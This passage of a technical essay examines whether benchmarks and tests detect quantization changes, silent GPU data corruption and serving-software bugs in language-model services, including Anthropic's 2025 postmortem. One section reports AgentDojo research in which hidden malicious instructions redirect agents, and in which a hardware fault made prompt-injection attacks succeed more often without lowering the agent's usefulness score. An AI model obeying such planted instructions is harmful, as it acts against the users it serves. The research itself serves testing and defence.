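- MMMU Pro, which uses varied images to test how the software prepares them for the model
- AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with up to 98,304 tokens per answer
- a test of whether the model calls software tools at the right moments and in a valid format
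- SWE-Bench, a set of complete programming tasks, which the public release omits because it needs a separate protected environment

Kimi includes the mathematics competition because long answers reveal quantization damage and errors in the stored attention results that short benchmarks miss. Suppose a defect spoils one token in 100,000. A one-token answer to a multiple-choice question will almost never show it, but an answer of 50,000 tokens has a 39% chance of containing at least one spoiled token. The model also rereads its stored results for every new token, so one corrupted entry can affect every later token.

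The verifier makes this test more precise by averaging 32 runs of 30 problems, or 960 answers. Kimi's own service scores 98.4%, and at that score, chance variation in the average has a standard deviation of at most about 0.4 points. In single greedy runs on the previous year's competition, rounding alone produced a standard deviation of nine points for one model.

Tool calls also expose errors, because a program has to parse them and one wrong character can make a call fail. A reader would hardly notice the same error in ordinary prose. Errors add up when a model works as an agent. If 99% of calls are valid, a task with 20 calls has about an 18% chance of containing an invalid one.

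The full procedure took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. That may be reasonable for a provider but is a lot for an individual customer.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what the tool-call test found in that serving program. In a run of about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls. vLLM, running the public weights, produced 218. An engineer traced the failures to three defects:

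- vLLM silently dropped a setting that tells the prompt template to begin the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of making a call.
- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the template inserted the list's program code into the prompt.
- The parser discarded otherwise valid calls if their identifiers departed slightly from the official format.

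After repairs to the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls still failed, partly because the model called tools that were not in the request. Moonshot's own service prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can generate, which vLLM could not yet do.

None of these defects was in the numerics, so a customer who blamed quantization for the missing calls would have been wrong. The engineer found the template defect by building the prompts outside vLLM and sending them to a lower-level interface, which removed most of the failures. The test changed only the software that prepares the prompt and kept the weights and kernels the same.

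The verifier can therefore expose serious defects, but Kimi's announcement does not give the share of services with 8-bit weights that would also pass.

### An official rule that accepts altered numerics

MLPerf, an industry benchmark for the speed of AI systems, officially defines how accurate a submission must be. In the closed division, where submissions must be comparable, MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines* require at least 99% or 99.9% of the reference model's accuracy, depending on the task. If the reference scores 80%, a submission needs at least 79.2% or 79.92%. Most reference models use FP32. Companies may quantize the weights but may not otherwise alter them. Dell Technologies, describing an earlier round, adds that companies may use sample data to choose the quantization settings (calibration) but may not retrain the model.

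Submitters use this freedom. NVIDIA's *Data Center / Cloud*, a page of benchmark results, reports that the company used the 4-bit format NVFP4 extensively in all its DeepSeek-R1 and Llama submissions.

For its 2026 benchmark based on OpenAI's GPT-OSS, MLCommons (2026) also requires an accuracy check during the speed run, to catch systems that are accurate only in untimed runs. The check uses one of the three accuracy datasets, because using all three would take too much computation. The average answer length must also be within 10% of the reference length, presumably because a system could otherwise gain speed by writing less.

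Meeting the target certifies a score on named datasets, not a number format.

### Equal scores can hide changed answers

Gains and losses can cancel out and leave a score almost unchanged, as in Rane's FP8 test. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared models quantized by six methods with their 16-bit originals on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the originals', but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which Dutta and colleagues call flips.

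A model is usually less sure of its wrong answers than its right ones, so quantization changes the wrong ones more easily. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of wrong ones. At those rates, if 650 of 1,000 answers were right, about 33 of them would become wrong. Of the 350 wrong answers, 46 would change, and if each landed on one of the other three options at random, 15 would become right. In total, 48 answers would switch between right and wrong, but accuracy would fall by only 1.7 points. In practice, more than a third of the changed wrong answers usually become right, so the gains offset even more of the losses.

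Flips may indicate damage that the benchmark misses. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' conversations out of ten. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 in 16 bits, 7.06 in an 8-bit version and 7.02 in a 4-bit version, although both quantized versions were within one point of the original on MMLU. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test has just 80 questions and some quantized versions of smaller models scored higher than the originals. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely resembles the customer's task.

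Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) object in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that flips also occur in unaltered models. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions in several configurations and compared each run with an initial BF16 run on H100 GPUs.

| Change | Flipped grades | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None, just a second run | 1.3% | +0.02 |
| A100 instead of H100 | 2.7% | +0.14 |
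| FP8 model | 8.7% | +0.04 |
| FP8 for attention and its stored results | 9.0% | −0.79 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 |

The two FP8 versions have almost the same share of flips, but only one became less accurate. Kübler and colleagues tell them apart with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which the two systems got different grades. If the altered system is as accurate as the original, a flip is equally likely to go in either direction.

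With FP8 attention, about 2,280 grades flipped, roughly 1,240 for the worse and 1,040 for the better. An even split would be 1,140 each, with a standard deviation of about 24, so the observed split is more than four standard deviations away. For the FP8 model, about 1,100 grades flipped in each direction. Treating the two scores as independent would obscure much of this evidence, because the shared difficulty of the questions would count as noise.

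But failing to detect a drop does not show that there is none, so Singh recommends an equivalence test, in which the tester first declares a margin m, such as two points, and then has to show that the true difference is smaller. If the share of flipped grades is p, the number of questions required is about

n ≈ 6.2 · p / m²

This allows a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a model whose true difference equals the margin, and gives an 80% chance of certifying a model with no difference. With p = 14%, the typical value for MMLU in Singh's data, a two-point margin requires 2,164 questions and a one-point margin 8,656. The required number of questions rises with the proportion of answers that flip, even when the gains and losses cancel exactly.

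Singh applied this standard to 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The scores were identical in 145 of them, but some grades had flipped in 128 of those 145. Among recent comparisons from one vendor, 78% had too few questions either to detect a difference or to certify equivalence within two points. None of the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh examined had stated a margin in advance. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) also argues that benchmark comparisons of quantized models are routinely too small.

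The same thing happens with image classifiers. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), 8-bit versions that kept their accuracy still changed 2.4% to 4.1% of their decisions. Two 8-bit copies of a model, calibrated on different sample images, disagreed with each other about as often.

### What the customer can conclude about precision

If a two-sample test rejects the null hypothesis, the customer has good evidence that the service differs from the reference. Quantization is one possible cause, but so are a different temperature, a faulty prompt template or a missing space. If someone has measured the test's power for that model and those prompts, a pass may be good evidence that the provider does not serve every request from a 4-bit model. For several 8-bit models, however, the tests had almost no power.

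An equivalence test on a benchmark can support the claim that a model's accuracy on questions of this kind is within, say, two points of the original's. It does not limit how many answers changed. It also cannot show that the model runs in BF16, however many questions it includes, because an FP8 version may be just as accurate. Kübler and colleagues' FP8 model scored 42.48%, and the BF16 original scored 42.43%.

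Passing the vendor verifier or meeting MLPerf's targets supports the claim that a model performs adequately on the tasks tested, which may be all that a customer with similar tasks needs.

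## Would an evaluation notice a chip that computes wrongly?

A service can use the number format it advertises and still return wrong results because one of its chips is defective. If the chip raises no error signal, this is called silent data corruption. An evaluation can detect such a chip only if it runs on that chip, the chip makes an error during the run, and the error changes something the tester can see.

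### How a chip comes to compute wrongly

A soft error happens when something like a high-energy particle strikes a circuit and flips a bit, after which the chip works as well as before. Lasting defects, from wear or from manufacturing flaws that the factory's tests missed, cause errors that recur on the same chip. In July 2025 Meta wrote that engineers had reduced bit flips from soft errors to about one fault per million devices, but that silent data corruption now occurs at about one fault per thousand devices. Meta attributes the increase to denser circuits in AI accelerators.

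Two studies from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, also point to lasting damage. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the company's training clusters. Tests before deployment revealed only a quarter of the faults. Another quarter appeared within two months of deployment, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU began making errors, it usually made more of them over time. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the arithmetic circuits.

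The other study, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), reports that every detected incident could be reproduced on the GPU where it had first occurred. One GPU passed all offline tests after a reboot, but the same fault returned a month later.

A damaged chip can still compute correctly most of the time. If damage leaves one wire permanently at 0, for example, the chip can go wrong only on inputs that need that wire to carry a 1. Damage can also slow a signal so that it arrives too late under some conditions and in time under others. Meta lists data, voltage, frequency, temperature and age among these conditions. Errors also depend on the instruction, because different instructions use different circuits.

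Zheng and colleagues ran matrix multiplications in six number formats on four defective GPUs:

| GPU | FP32, CUDA cores | FP64, CUDA cores | BF16 and FP16, tensor cores | TF32 and 8-bit integers, tensor cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | correct |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |

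All four GPUs multiplied correctly in BF16 and FP16, so a test of 16-bit matrix multiplication would have passed them all. A language model might still have triggered some of the faults, since models usually compute other steps, such as normalization, in FP32 on the CUDA cores. Lei and colleagues found the opposite problem in a GPU where one execution unit returned wrong results for a BF16 matrix instruction, while the general-purpose cores in the same unit handled the same inputs correctly.

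Even the right instruction with the right data may not trigger a fault every time. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on one defective GPU with identical settings, and the training loss (the measure of the model's prediction error) differed in only one run. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated that multiplication 920,000 times. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. They estimate the error rate at about two in a billion, presumably per computed value. Scaling the inputs up or down could make the errors disappear.

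Ordinary monitoring does not reveal such faults, so finding them requires checking the results of the chip's computations. Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found nothing unusual in the defective chips' memory-error counts, clock frequencies, temperatures or status registers.

### How often tests find defective chips

Lei and colleagues built a detector, AEGIS, that checks calculations while a model trains. Training performs some calculations twice anyway, and AEGIS compares the two results. It also adds up the values in selected matrix multiplications in two ways and, if the sums differ suspiciously, repeats the multiplication when the GPU is idle. These checks are small reference runs rather than a behavioural evaluation.

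AEGIS detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours of production training. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Google estimated a similar frequency for its Gemini training, one event every week or two. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure in training, such as a loss that was no longer a number. Other checks found one more faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover.

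Eight of the faulty machines were available for further tests. The vendor's diagnostics, which take hours, found two of them. AEGIS found all eight, given ten training runs on each. This comparison puts the diagnostics at a disadvantage, because these machines had already passed strict offline tests before they joined the cluster. An earlier study cited by Lei and colleagues put the diagnostics' detection rate at about 70%.

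Zheng and colleagues report how many of their confirmed defective GPUs each method found, by then 40 in all:

| Method | Share found |
|---|---|
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| GPU-Burn, a stress test that repeats matrix multiplications | 20% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose faults | 37.5% |
| Watching the loss and the size of the weight updates | 25% |
| SDCHunter, which replays the original training workload and compares the bits | 100% |

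The 100% figure is partly circular because SDCHunter, the company's own system, helped decide which GPUs counted as defective. A GPU it missed would probably not be in the total. With artificially injected faults, it found 91%. The low figures for the stress tests are more informative, and the range of error rates helps explain them. Some GPUs made an error every time engineers replayed the workload that had exposed them, and others only once in 100 million replays.

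Neither study measured how many of these GPUs a benchmark of a model's answers would have found. A benchmark has the advantage over a synthetic stress test of running the same kernels as the real service. But it usually checks only the final answers, whereas the stress tests check the arithmetic directly.

### What defective machines did to training

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed its tests. They paired each of 15 defective machines with a healthy one and trained the same model on both. Their compiler fixed the order of all operations, and the healthy machines produced bit-identical results, so any difference within a pair was corruption.

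When the researchers corrected the results after every attention layer and feedforward network, three of the 15 defective machines made no errors. On the worst machine, about 3% of the values the attention layers computed were wrong. Some wrong values differed from the correct ones by a factor of more than 100. But the gradient, which determines how each training step adjusts the weights, was never off by more than 5.1% of its size.

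When errors accumulated while a model trained from scratch, the loss stayed nearly identical to that on the healthy machine, although the weights drifted steadily apart. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its weights drifted away quickly. An engineer watching the loss would not have noticed a fault on any of the 15 machines.

The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, on sets of multiple-choice questions. On CosmosQA, a test of reading comprehension, the model from the healthy machine scored 90.8%. Shuffling the training data differently on the same machine gave 89.5%. Most of the defective machines produced models that scored between 90% and 91%, but one produced a model that scored zero. That model's training loss had jumped just before training ended. Similar jumps on two other machines came earlier, and training had time to recover. The machine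 that produced the zero-scoring model also produced normal models for mathematics questions and for elementary science questions.

Any evaluation would have caught the model that scored zero. The other models' scores contained almost no evidence about the hardware, because the defective machines changed no more answers than a different shuffle of the data did. Comparing the finished model's outputs bit for bit would not have helped either, because once corruption has altered the weights, a healthy chip reproduces the altered model's answers exactly. A tester can detect the damage only by repeating all or part of the training.

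Monitoring a chip closely can also suppress its errors. Ma and colleagues found that errors on one machine were very rare over 4,000 training steps when they stopped to compare results after every part of each layer. When they compared only once per step, they found errors at every step. They think the frequent pauses reduced the load on the chip. Zheng and colleagues also found that detailed monitoring lowered the error rate on two GPUs. An evaluation on a lightly loaded machine may therefore miss faults that appear under full production load.

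Simulations support the general pattern. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated lasting GPU faults in 7,664 training runs. Models tolerated infrequent errors, but faults in some circuits, and with some number formats, ruined training even at moderate rates.

### Following one wrong bit to the answer

A model that only answers questions does not update its weights, so an error can affect an answer only if it reaches the output during the same request or stays in memory until a later one. Huang and colleagues measured how often this happens by injecting faults into three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on thirteen tasks covering reasoning, languages, mathematics and programming. In each run they flipped one bit, either in a stored weight (a memory fault) or in an intermediate value (a computation fault). The models ran in FP16 with greedy decoding.

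The effect of a bit flip depends mostly on which bit it changes. If the value 0.2 is stored in FP16, flipping the last bit of its significand changes it by less than 0.1%, about as much as ordinary rounding, but flipping the highest bit of its exponent multiplies it by 2¹⁶, to about 13,000. BF16 has a longer exponent, so the same flip multiplies 0.2 by 2¹²⁸, to about 7 × 10³⁷. Huang and colleagues found that models recovered best from flips in quantized integers, followed by FP16, FP32 and finally BF16.

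On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's Phi model scored 84% without faults. Flipping the highest exponent bit lowered the score to 63%, while flipping other bits gave scores between 80% and 93%. Since a fault should not raise a score by nine points, the differences among the other bits are probably mostly noise. The drop to 63% is less likely to be noise because it is larger, and the same bit was the most harmful for the other models too.

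The timing of the fault also matters. The next table gives the results of Huang and colleagues, averaged over all three models and thirteen tasks. Without faults, the average accuracy was 59.2%.

| When the fault occurred | Loss from a computation fault (points) | Loss from a memory fault (points) |
|---|---|---|
| While processing the prompt | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| While producing the first token | 2.4 | 1.2 |
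| While producing a later token | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Nine of the thirteen tasks were multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, where the first token is the answer and later faults can't change it. In long answers, a few tokens matter much more than the rest. For one mathematics problem, faults at most of the steps had almost no effect, but faults at two steps lowered accuracy by up to ten points. These may be the steps where the model writes a number that it uses later.

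Faults in the last three or four blocks of a model did slightly more harm than faults in earlier blocks, because fewer operations remained to dilute them. On ARC, a set of science questions, Phi scored between 81.3% and 82.2% with faults in its first 29 blocks, and between 80.2% and 80.4% with faults in the last three. Within the last block, the most sensitive operation was the one that shrinks the feedforward network's output back to its normal width. Mixture-of-experts models were less affected by faults in their weights, because each request uses only some of the weights.

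Errors in the stored attention results lowered ARC scores less on average, by between 0.2 and 0.8 points, but the effect again varied widely. Faults in these results at layer 8 of Phi left its score at 82.5%, while faults at layer 9 reduced it to 73.3%.

These changes in accuracy give only a rough idea of masking, because some faults turn wrong answers into right ones. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted masked faults directly in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*. They flipped bits in the instructions of an A100 GPU while it ran six small models. A single flip had no visible effect in about 78% of runs. With eight flips in the same run, that fell to 14%, as expected if each flip independently had a 78% chance of being harmless.

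Most of the visible effects were crashes, which no tester would overlook. At almost every bit position they tested, at most about 1% of flips changed the text without a crash. The exception was again the highest exponent bit, where up to 24% did. Chai and colleagues also traced errors through the network and found that an error that changed the output of an attention layer or a feedforward network reached the final answer in only about 3% to 6% of cases. For errors in the last step, which produces the logits, the figure was as high as 18% in one model.

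These masking rates may not hold for real chips, because real faults often look different from injected ones. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated an NVIDIA data-centre GPU design running 63 small test programs with permanent damage to individual logic gates. They collected about 600 million wrong values, half of which were zero. Of the values with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had only one bit wrong, and exponent bits were the least likely to be affected.

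Random single flips hit the dangerous exponent bit more often than real damage seems to, so they overstate how far off a typical wrong value is. But they understate how many values go wrong together. In the simulation, damage to a control circuit often corrupted between 20% and 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processors, while damage to an arithmetic circuit usually affected far fewer values. An evaluation run on the damaged chip could hardly miss corruption on the scale caused by the control circuit.

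Checking for infinities and invalid numbers is a common way to look for corruption, but only 1% of the wrong values in the simulation were of this kind. The check may find more than 1% of faults, since one fault can produce many wrong values and a single infinity among them is enough. Still, Lei and colleagues saw a training failure in only three of their 18 incidents.

### Faults in a model that acts as an agent

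An agent uses a model repeatedly, so it has more chances both to suffer from a fault and to recover from one. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) compared more than 2,400 normal runs with more than 4,300 runs in which they flipped two bits of one randomly chosen weight and left it corrupted throughout. They chose two bits because the error-correcting memory in modern GPUs repairs single flips.

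HomeBench tests whether a model gives the right commands to devices in a smart home. The faults lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, from 75.6% to 71.4%. Its average output grew by 51.3%, from 1,656 tokens to 2,505. Most outputs hardly changed in length, and nearly all of the growth came from a few runs in which the model repeated a single token until it reached the limit. A tester who recorded only accuracy could easily attribute the four-point drop to something else, but one who also looked at the longest outputs would probably notice the fault immediately.

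In AgentDojo, where agents use software tools over several turns, they sometimes repaired their own mistakes. With the two Qwen models, the agent still completed the task correctly in about a quarter of the runs that contained a malformed tool call. It either saw that its action had changed nothing and tried again, or compared its call with the tool's specification. Other errors looked entirely normal. The commands were valid, but in one case the model misread a number, and in another it changed a transaction without reason.

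AgentDojo also measures security, by hiding malicious instructions in the material that an agent reads. On average the faults had little effect on the share of successful attacks, which went from 32.7% to 32.5% for one model, from 2.6% to 3.0% for another, and from 51.3% to 49.7% for the third. In a separate test of harmful decisions, one model took harmful actions more often under faults (42.2% instead of 33.3%), and the other two took them slightly less often.

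A single fault can have a much larger effect than the average fault. Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had caused an attack to succeed and ran the corrupted model on all the AgentDojo tasks. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time instead of 31%, and in the tasks set in a workplace chat program their success rate rose from 57% to 92%. Across all tasks, the share done correctly went from 56% to 58%. The corrupted model would therefore have passed a test of usefulness alone, and might even have scored higher than the original.

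This shows that a fault can weaken security without reducing usefulness, but not how often faults do this, because the researchers selected the fault for its effect. Chance may also have contributed. If each figure came from a single pass through 100 tasks, the difference between two figures would have a standard deviation of about seven points, so a rise of 12 points would not be conclusive. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from normal variation between runs.

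### The chance that a test includes a defective chip

So far the defective chip has been part of the test. An evaluation of a large service may run on only a small share of its chips. If one device in 1,000 is defective and the tester uses 64 devices chosen at random, the chance that none of them is defective is

0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 0.938

So the evaluation misses every defective device about 94% of the time, however good its questions are.

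The rate of one in 1,000 comes from Meta, and the other fleet data allow a rough check. AEGIS ran on training jobs of around 10,000 GPUs and found 13 faulty ones. That is one in 770 over about five months of continuous use if the same 10,000 GPUs did all the work, and a lower rate if more took part. Ma and colleagues report that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. That is about one interruption per 2,700 GPUs, but it leaves out any fault that did not stop the training. Zheng and colleagues do not say how many GPUs their 40 defective ones came from, so their study gives no rate.

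| Share of devices that are defective | Chance that 64 devices include none | Devices needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 53% | 300 |
| 1 in 770 | 92% | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 2,700 | 98% | 8,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.4% | 30,000 |

On the order of one in 1,000 GPUs therefore seems to turn out defective over some months. The share that is defective on a given day also depends on how quickly the operator finds and removes them. AEGIS detected 13 incidents in the first half of its deployment and five in the second, as faulty GPUs left the cluster. A fleet without such a detector could have a higher share of defective GPUs than one with it, even if both started with the same chips.

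Testing through the live service reaches more devices but runs fewer questions on each. Suppose a provider has 10,000 GPUs and runs a copy of the model on every group of eight. If one GPU in 1,000 is defective, about 0.8% of the 1,250 copies contain one. If the service distributes 3,000 test questions at random, about 24 will pass through a defective GPU. But each of the roughly ten defective GPUs will take part in only two or three answers, so the test can detect only those that make errors very often.

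Running every question on one defective chip helps, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the chip takes part in all 3,000 answers, each error has a 5% chance of changing the text, and the tester compares every answer with a perfect reference run.

| How often the chip makes an error | Chance that at least one answer differs |
|---|---|
| In every answer | nearly 100% |
| In 1 answer in 100 | 78% |
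| In 1 answer in 10,000 | 1.5% |
| In 1 answer in 1,000,000 | 0.015% |

The defective GPUs in ByteDance's clusters spanned this whole range and beyond, although replaying a training workload takes a different amount of computation from producing an answer. Behavioural evaluation can therefore be good at finding chips that fail constantly, provided it runs on them, but it will almost never find one that fails rarely.

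The tester in this example also had an exact reference. With ordinary grades, even constant errors are harder to notice. Suppose a chip made an error in every answer, and these errors turned 2% of right answers into wrong ones. A model that normally gets 60% of 3,000 questions right would lose about 36 of its 1,800 right answers. If the questions are a random sample, the number of right answers already varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 27.

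### Does a masked fault matter?

For an adequacy claim, a fault that changes no answer does not matter. People who want correct answers about cooking have no reason to care whether a soft error corrupted one of a billion intermediate values if it never affected the text, and engineers accept larger disturbances than that whenever they quantize a model.

The reply holds only if the fault is masked in actual use, and an evaluation shows at most that it was masked during the test. Real faults depend on the data, so a fault that is masked in testing can still corrupt results in use. For example, GPUs at ByteDance passed stress tests and then corrupted training runs. If the damage gets worse with age, a fault that is harmless today may also cause harm in six months.

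Low average harm is also a poor guide to risk when a single outcome can be very harmful. Most of the faults that Rubey and colleagues injected had little effect, but the one they replayed made a model considerably easier to attack, and the usefulness score did not reveal this. A lasting fault can affect everyone whose requests reach the same chip. Meta warns that a defective device can give wrong results to thousands of users, and that corrupted values can bypass privacy or integrity rules.

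Masking offers the least protection when the system stores its results and builds on them. In training, a wrong value that leaves the loss unchanged can still alter the weights, and every later step starts from the altered weights. Similarly, if an agent writes a wrong number into a database, later steps can build on it. A provider therefore can't rely on months of good answers from a GPU as evidence that it is fit for training models.

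## Why have production evaluations missed faults in the serving stack?

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's evaluations missed three faults in the software that serves its Claude models, and users noticed the worse answers first. A software fault should be easier for an evaluation to catch than a defective chip, because it can affect every machine that runs the software, while a defective chip affects only the requests that reach it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains what went wrong.

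Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Customers reach it through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Anthropic aims for the same quality on all of them, so engineers have to check each change to the serving stack on many combinations of chip and platform.

### Misrouted requests and corrupted tokens

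On 5 August, routing software began mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, increased the share, and it reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

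Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the previous message. Some users therefore got a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

On 25 August, Anthropic also deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. The answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic withdrew the change on 2 September.

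### How the most probable token disappeared

The third fault was in the step that chooses the next token. Claude's software uses top-p sampling: it ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws at random from those. Ranking the tokens is complicated on TPUs because the probabilities are spread across many chips.

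In December 2024, engineers discovered that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when greedy decoding should pick it, and they added a workaround. The cause was a mismatch in precision. Claude computes token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor is built for FP32, so the compiler, XLA, can save time by converting some operations to FP32. A default setting permits this, and according to a comment in Google's source code, it allows XLA to "increase the output precision of floating point operations".

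Extra precision can cause errors if only some operations use it. In the recipe example, suppose the exact probabilities are 0.5002 for "eggs" and 0.4993 for "butter". BF16 rounds both to 0.5, because its values are about 0.002 apart just below 0.5 and about 0.004 apart just above. Suppose one operation finds the highest probability in FP32, 0.5002, and the next keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that high. Neither token qualifies, so the software discards both, including the most probable one. This example is simplified, but Claude's software had a similar problem. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token disagreed, and the software sometimes dropped that token.

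The sampling code relied on all operations using the same precision, which the XLA compiler does not guarantee by default. The failure came from this mismatch, not from a defect in the compiler, which was working as designed.

In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the mismatch. The engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had solved the underlying problem, and this exposed another fault. The software used an approximate top-k operation, which finds the k most probable tokens quickly but may miss a few. JAX, a library often used with XLA, has such an operation, and its default target is to find 95% of the right tokens.

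One common approximation divides the vocabulary into buckets, keeps the highest value in each, and sorts only those. If tokens are divided randomly among 1,000 buckets, the second most probable token has a 0.1% chance of sharing a bucket with the most probable one and being dropped. The most probable token is always kept because it has the highest value in its bucket. This approximation therefore does little harm when it is implemented correctly.

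On Anthropic's TPUs, though, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable token. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it also depended on which operations ran before and after and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. On ordinary processors, the same code gave correct results.

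The workaround had masked this fault for about eight months. Evaluations during that time tested the top-k operation and the workaround together, so passing them was evidence only about the combination.

Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspects that it also affected some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. The evidence for Opus 3 was user complaints that fitted the fault. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, even after a long investigation, but they reversed the change there anyway.

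### Why the evaluations did not show the degradation

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the model themselves, and Anthropic releases the change to a small group of users first. Anthropic admits that the evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

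A fault that affects few requests hardly changes an average score. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right, and sending a request to the wrong server makes one in ten of its correct answers wrong. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score falls by about 0.05 percentage points. On a benchmark of 3,000 randomly chosen questions, the standard deviation from chance alone is about 0.9 points, so the benchmark would need about four million questions for the drop to equal two standard deviations. Even in the worst hour, with 16% of requests affected, the score would fall by only about one point.

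An agent's score can vary from run to run even when nobody changes the setup. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, temperature and agent software ten times each on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. Each combination's best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation. The runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens.

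The computer an agent works on also affects its score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic tested the same Claude model with different amounts of memory and processing power on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for coding agents. The model scored six points higher with no limits than with strict ones, partly because infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. Pass rates also seemed to vary with the time of day, though Anthropic did not measure this formally. The company advises scepticism about differences below three points unless the test setups are documented and match. By that standard, an evaluator could reasonably have dismissed a two-point drop caused by a serving fault.

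Better statistics would have helped detect some faults. Kübler and colleagues compared grades question by question and found a statistically significant drop of only 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model. They recommend their test for checking new kernels. They also found that many questions take compute but add almost no information, because their grades hardly ever change. Removing these questions nearly halved one benchmark of about 12,000 questions and kept 86% to 89% of the grades that quantization had changed.

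No statistical method can detect a fault that does not occur during the test. The top-k fault occurred only on TPUs and only at certain batch sizes, so an evaluation on GPUs, or on TPUs at other batch sizes, could not have triggered it. The detection probability d in the rule of three was therefore zero for those tests, however many questions they contained.

The routing error lay in the choice of server, so a tester who sent questions directly to a normal Sonnet 4 server would have bypassed it. A test could have exposed the error only if its questions went through the same load balancer as customers' requests.

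Even when a fault occurred during a test, the score might not have shown it. Anthropic observes that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, if a corrupted token causes a syntax error, an agent that runs the program can read the error message and fix the code, and the task still counts as solved. A grader that extracts only the final number from an answer ignores a Thai word in the second sentence, even though a user would plainly see it.

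The complaints were also hard to investigate. Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The three faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, so together they looked like random variation. When complaints surged on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

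### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic switched to an exact top-k operation, which had become fast enough to use, and standardized some other operations on FP32. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The test is narrow, but because it checks the text itself, it can catch a corrupted token even if the model recovers from it.

Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and announced that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Tests on those systems can encounter a routing error, but if the error affects only 0.8% of requests, a test is likely to reveal it only when each bad answer is recognisable, as with stray Thai characters. Anthropic does not report how often the new evaluations catch a broken implementation, so an outsider can't tell how strongly a pass indicates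 that an implementation works.

Anthropic also planned better tools for investigating complaints, and it still considers users' reports necessary alongside evaluations and monitoring.

### Similar complaints from different layers

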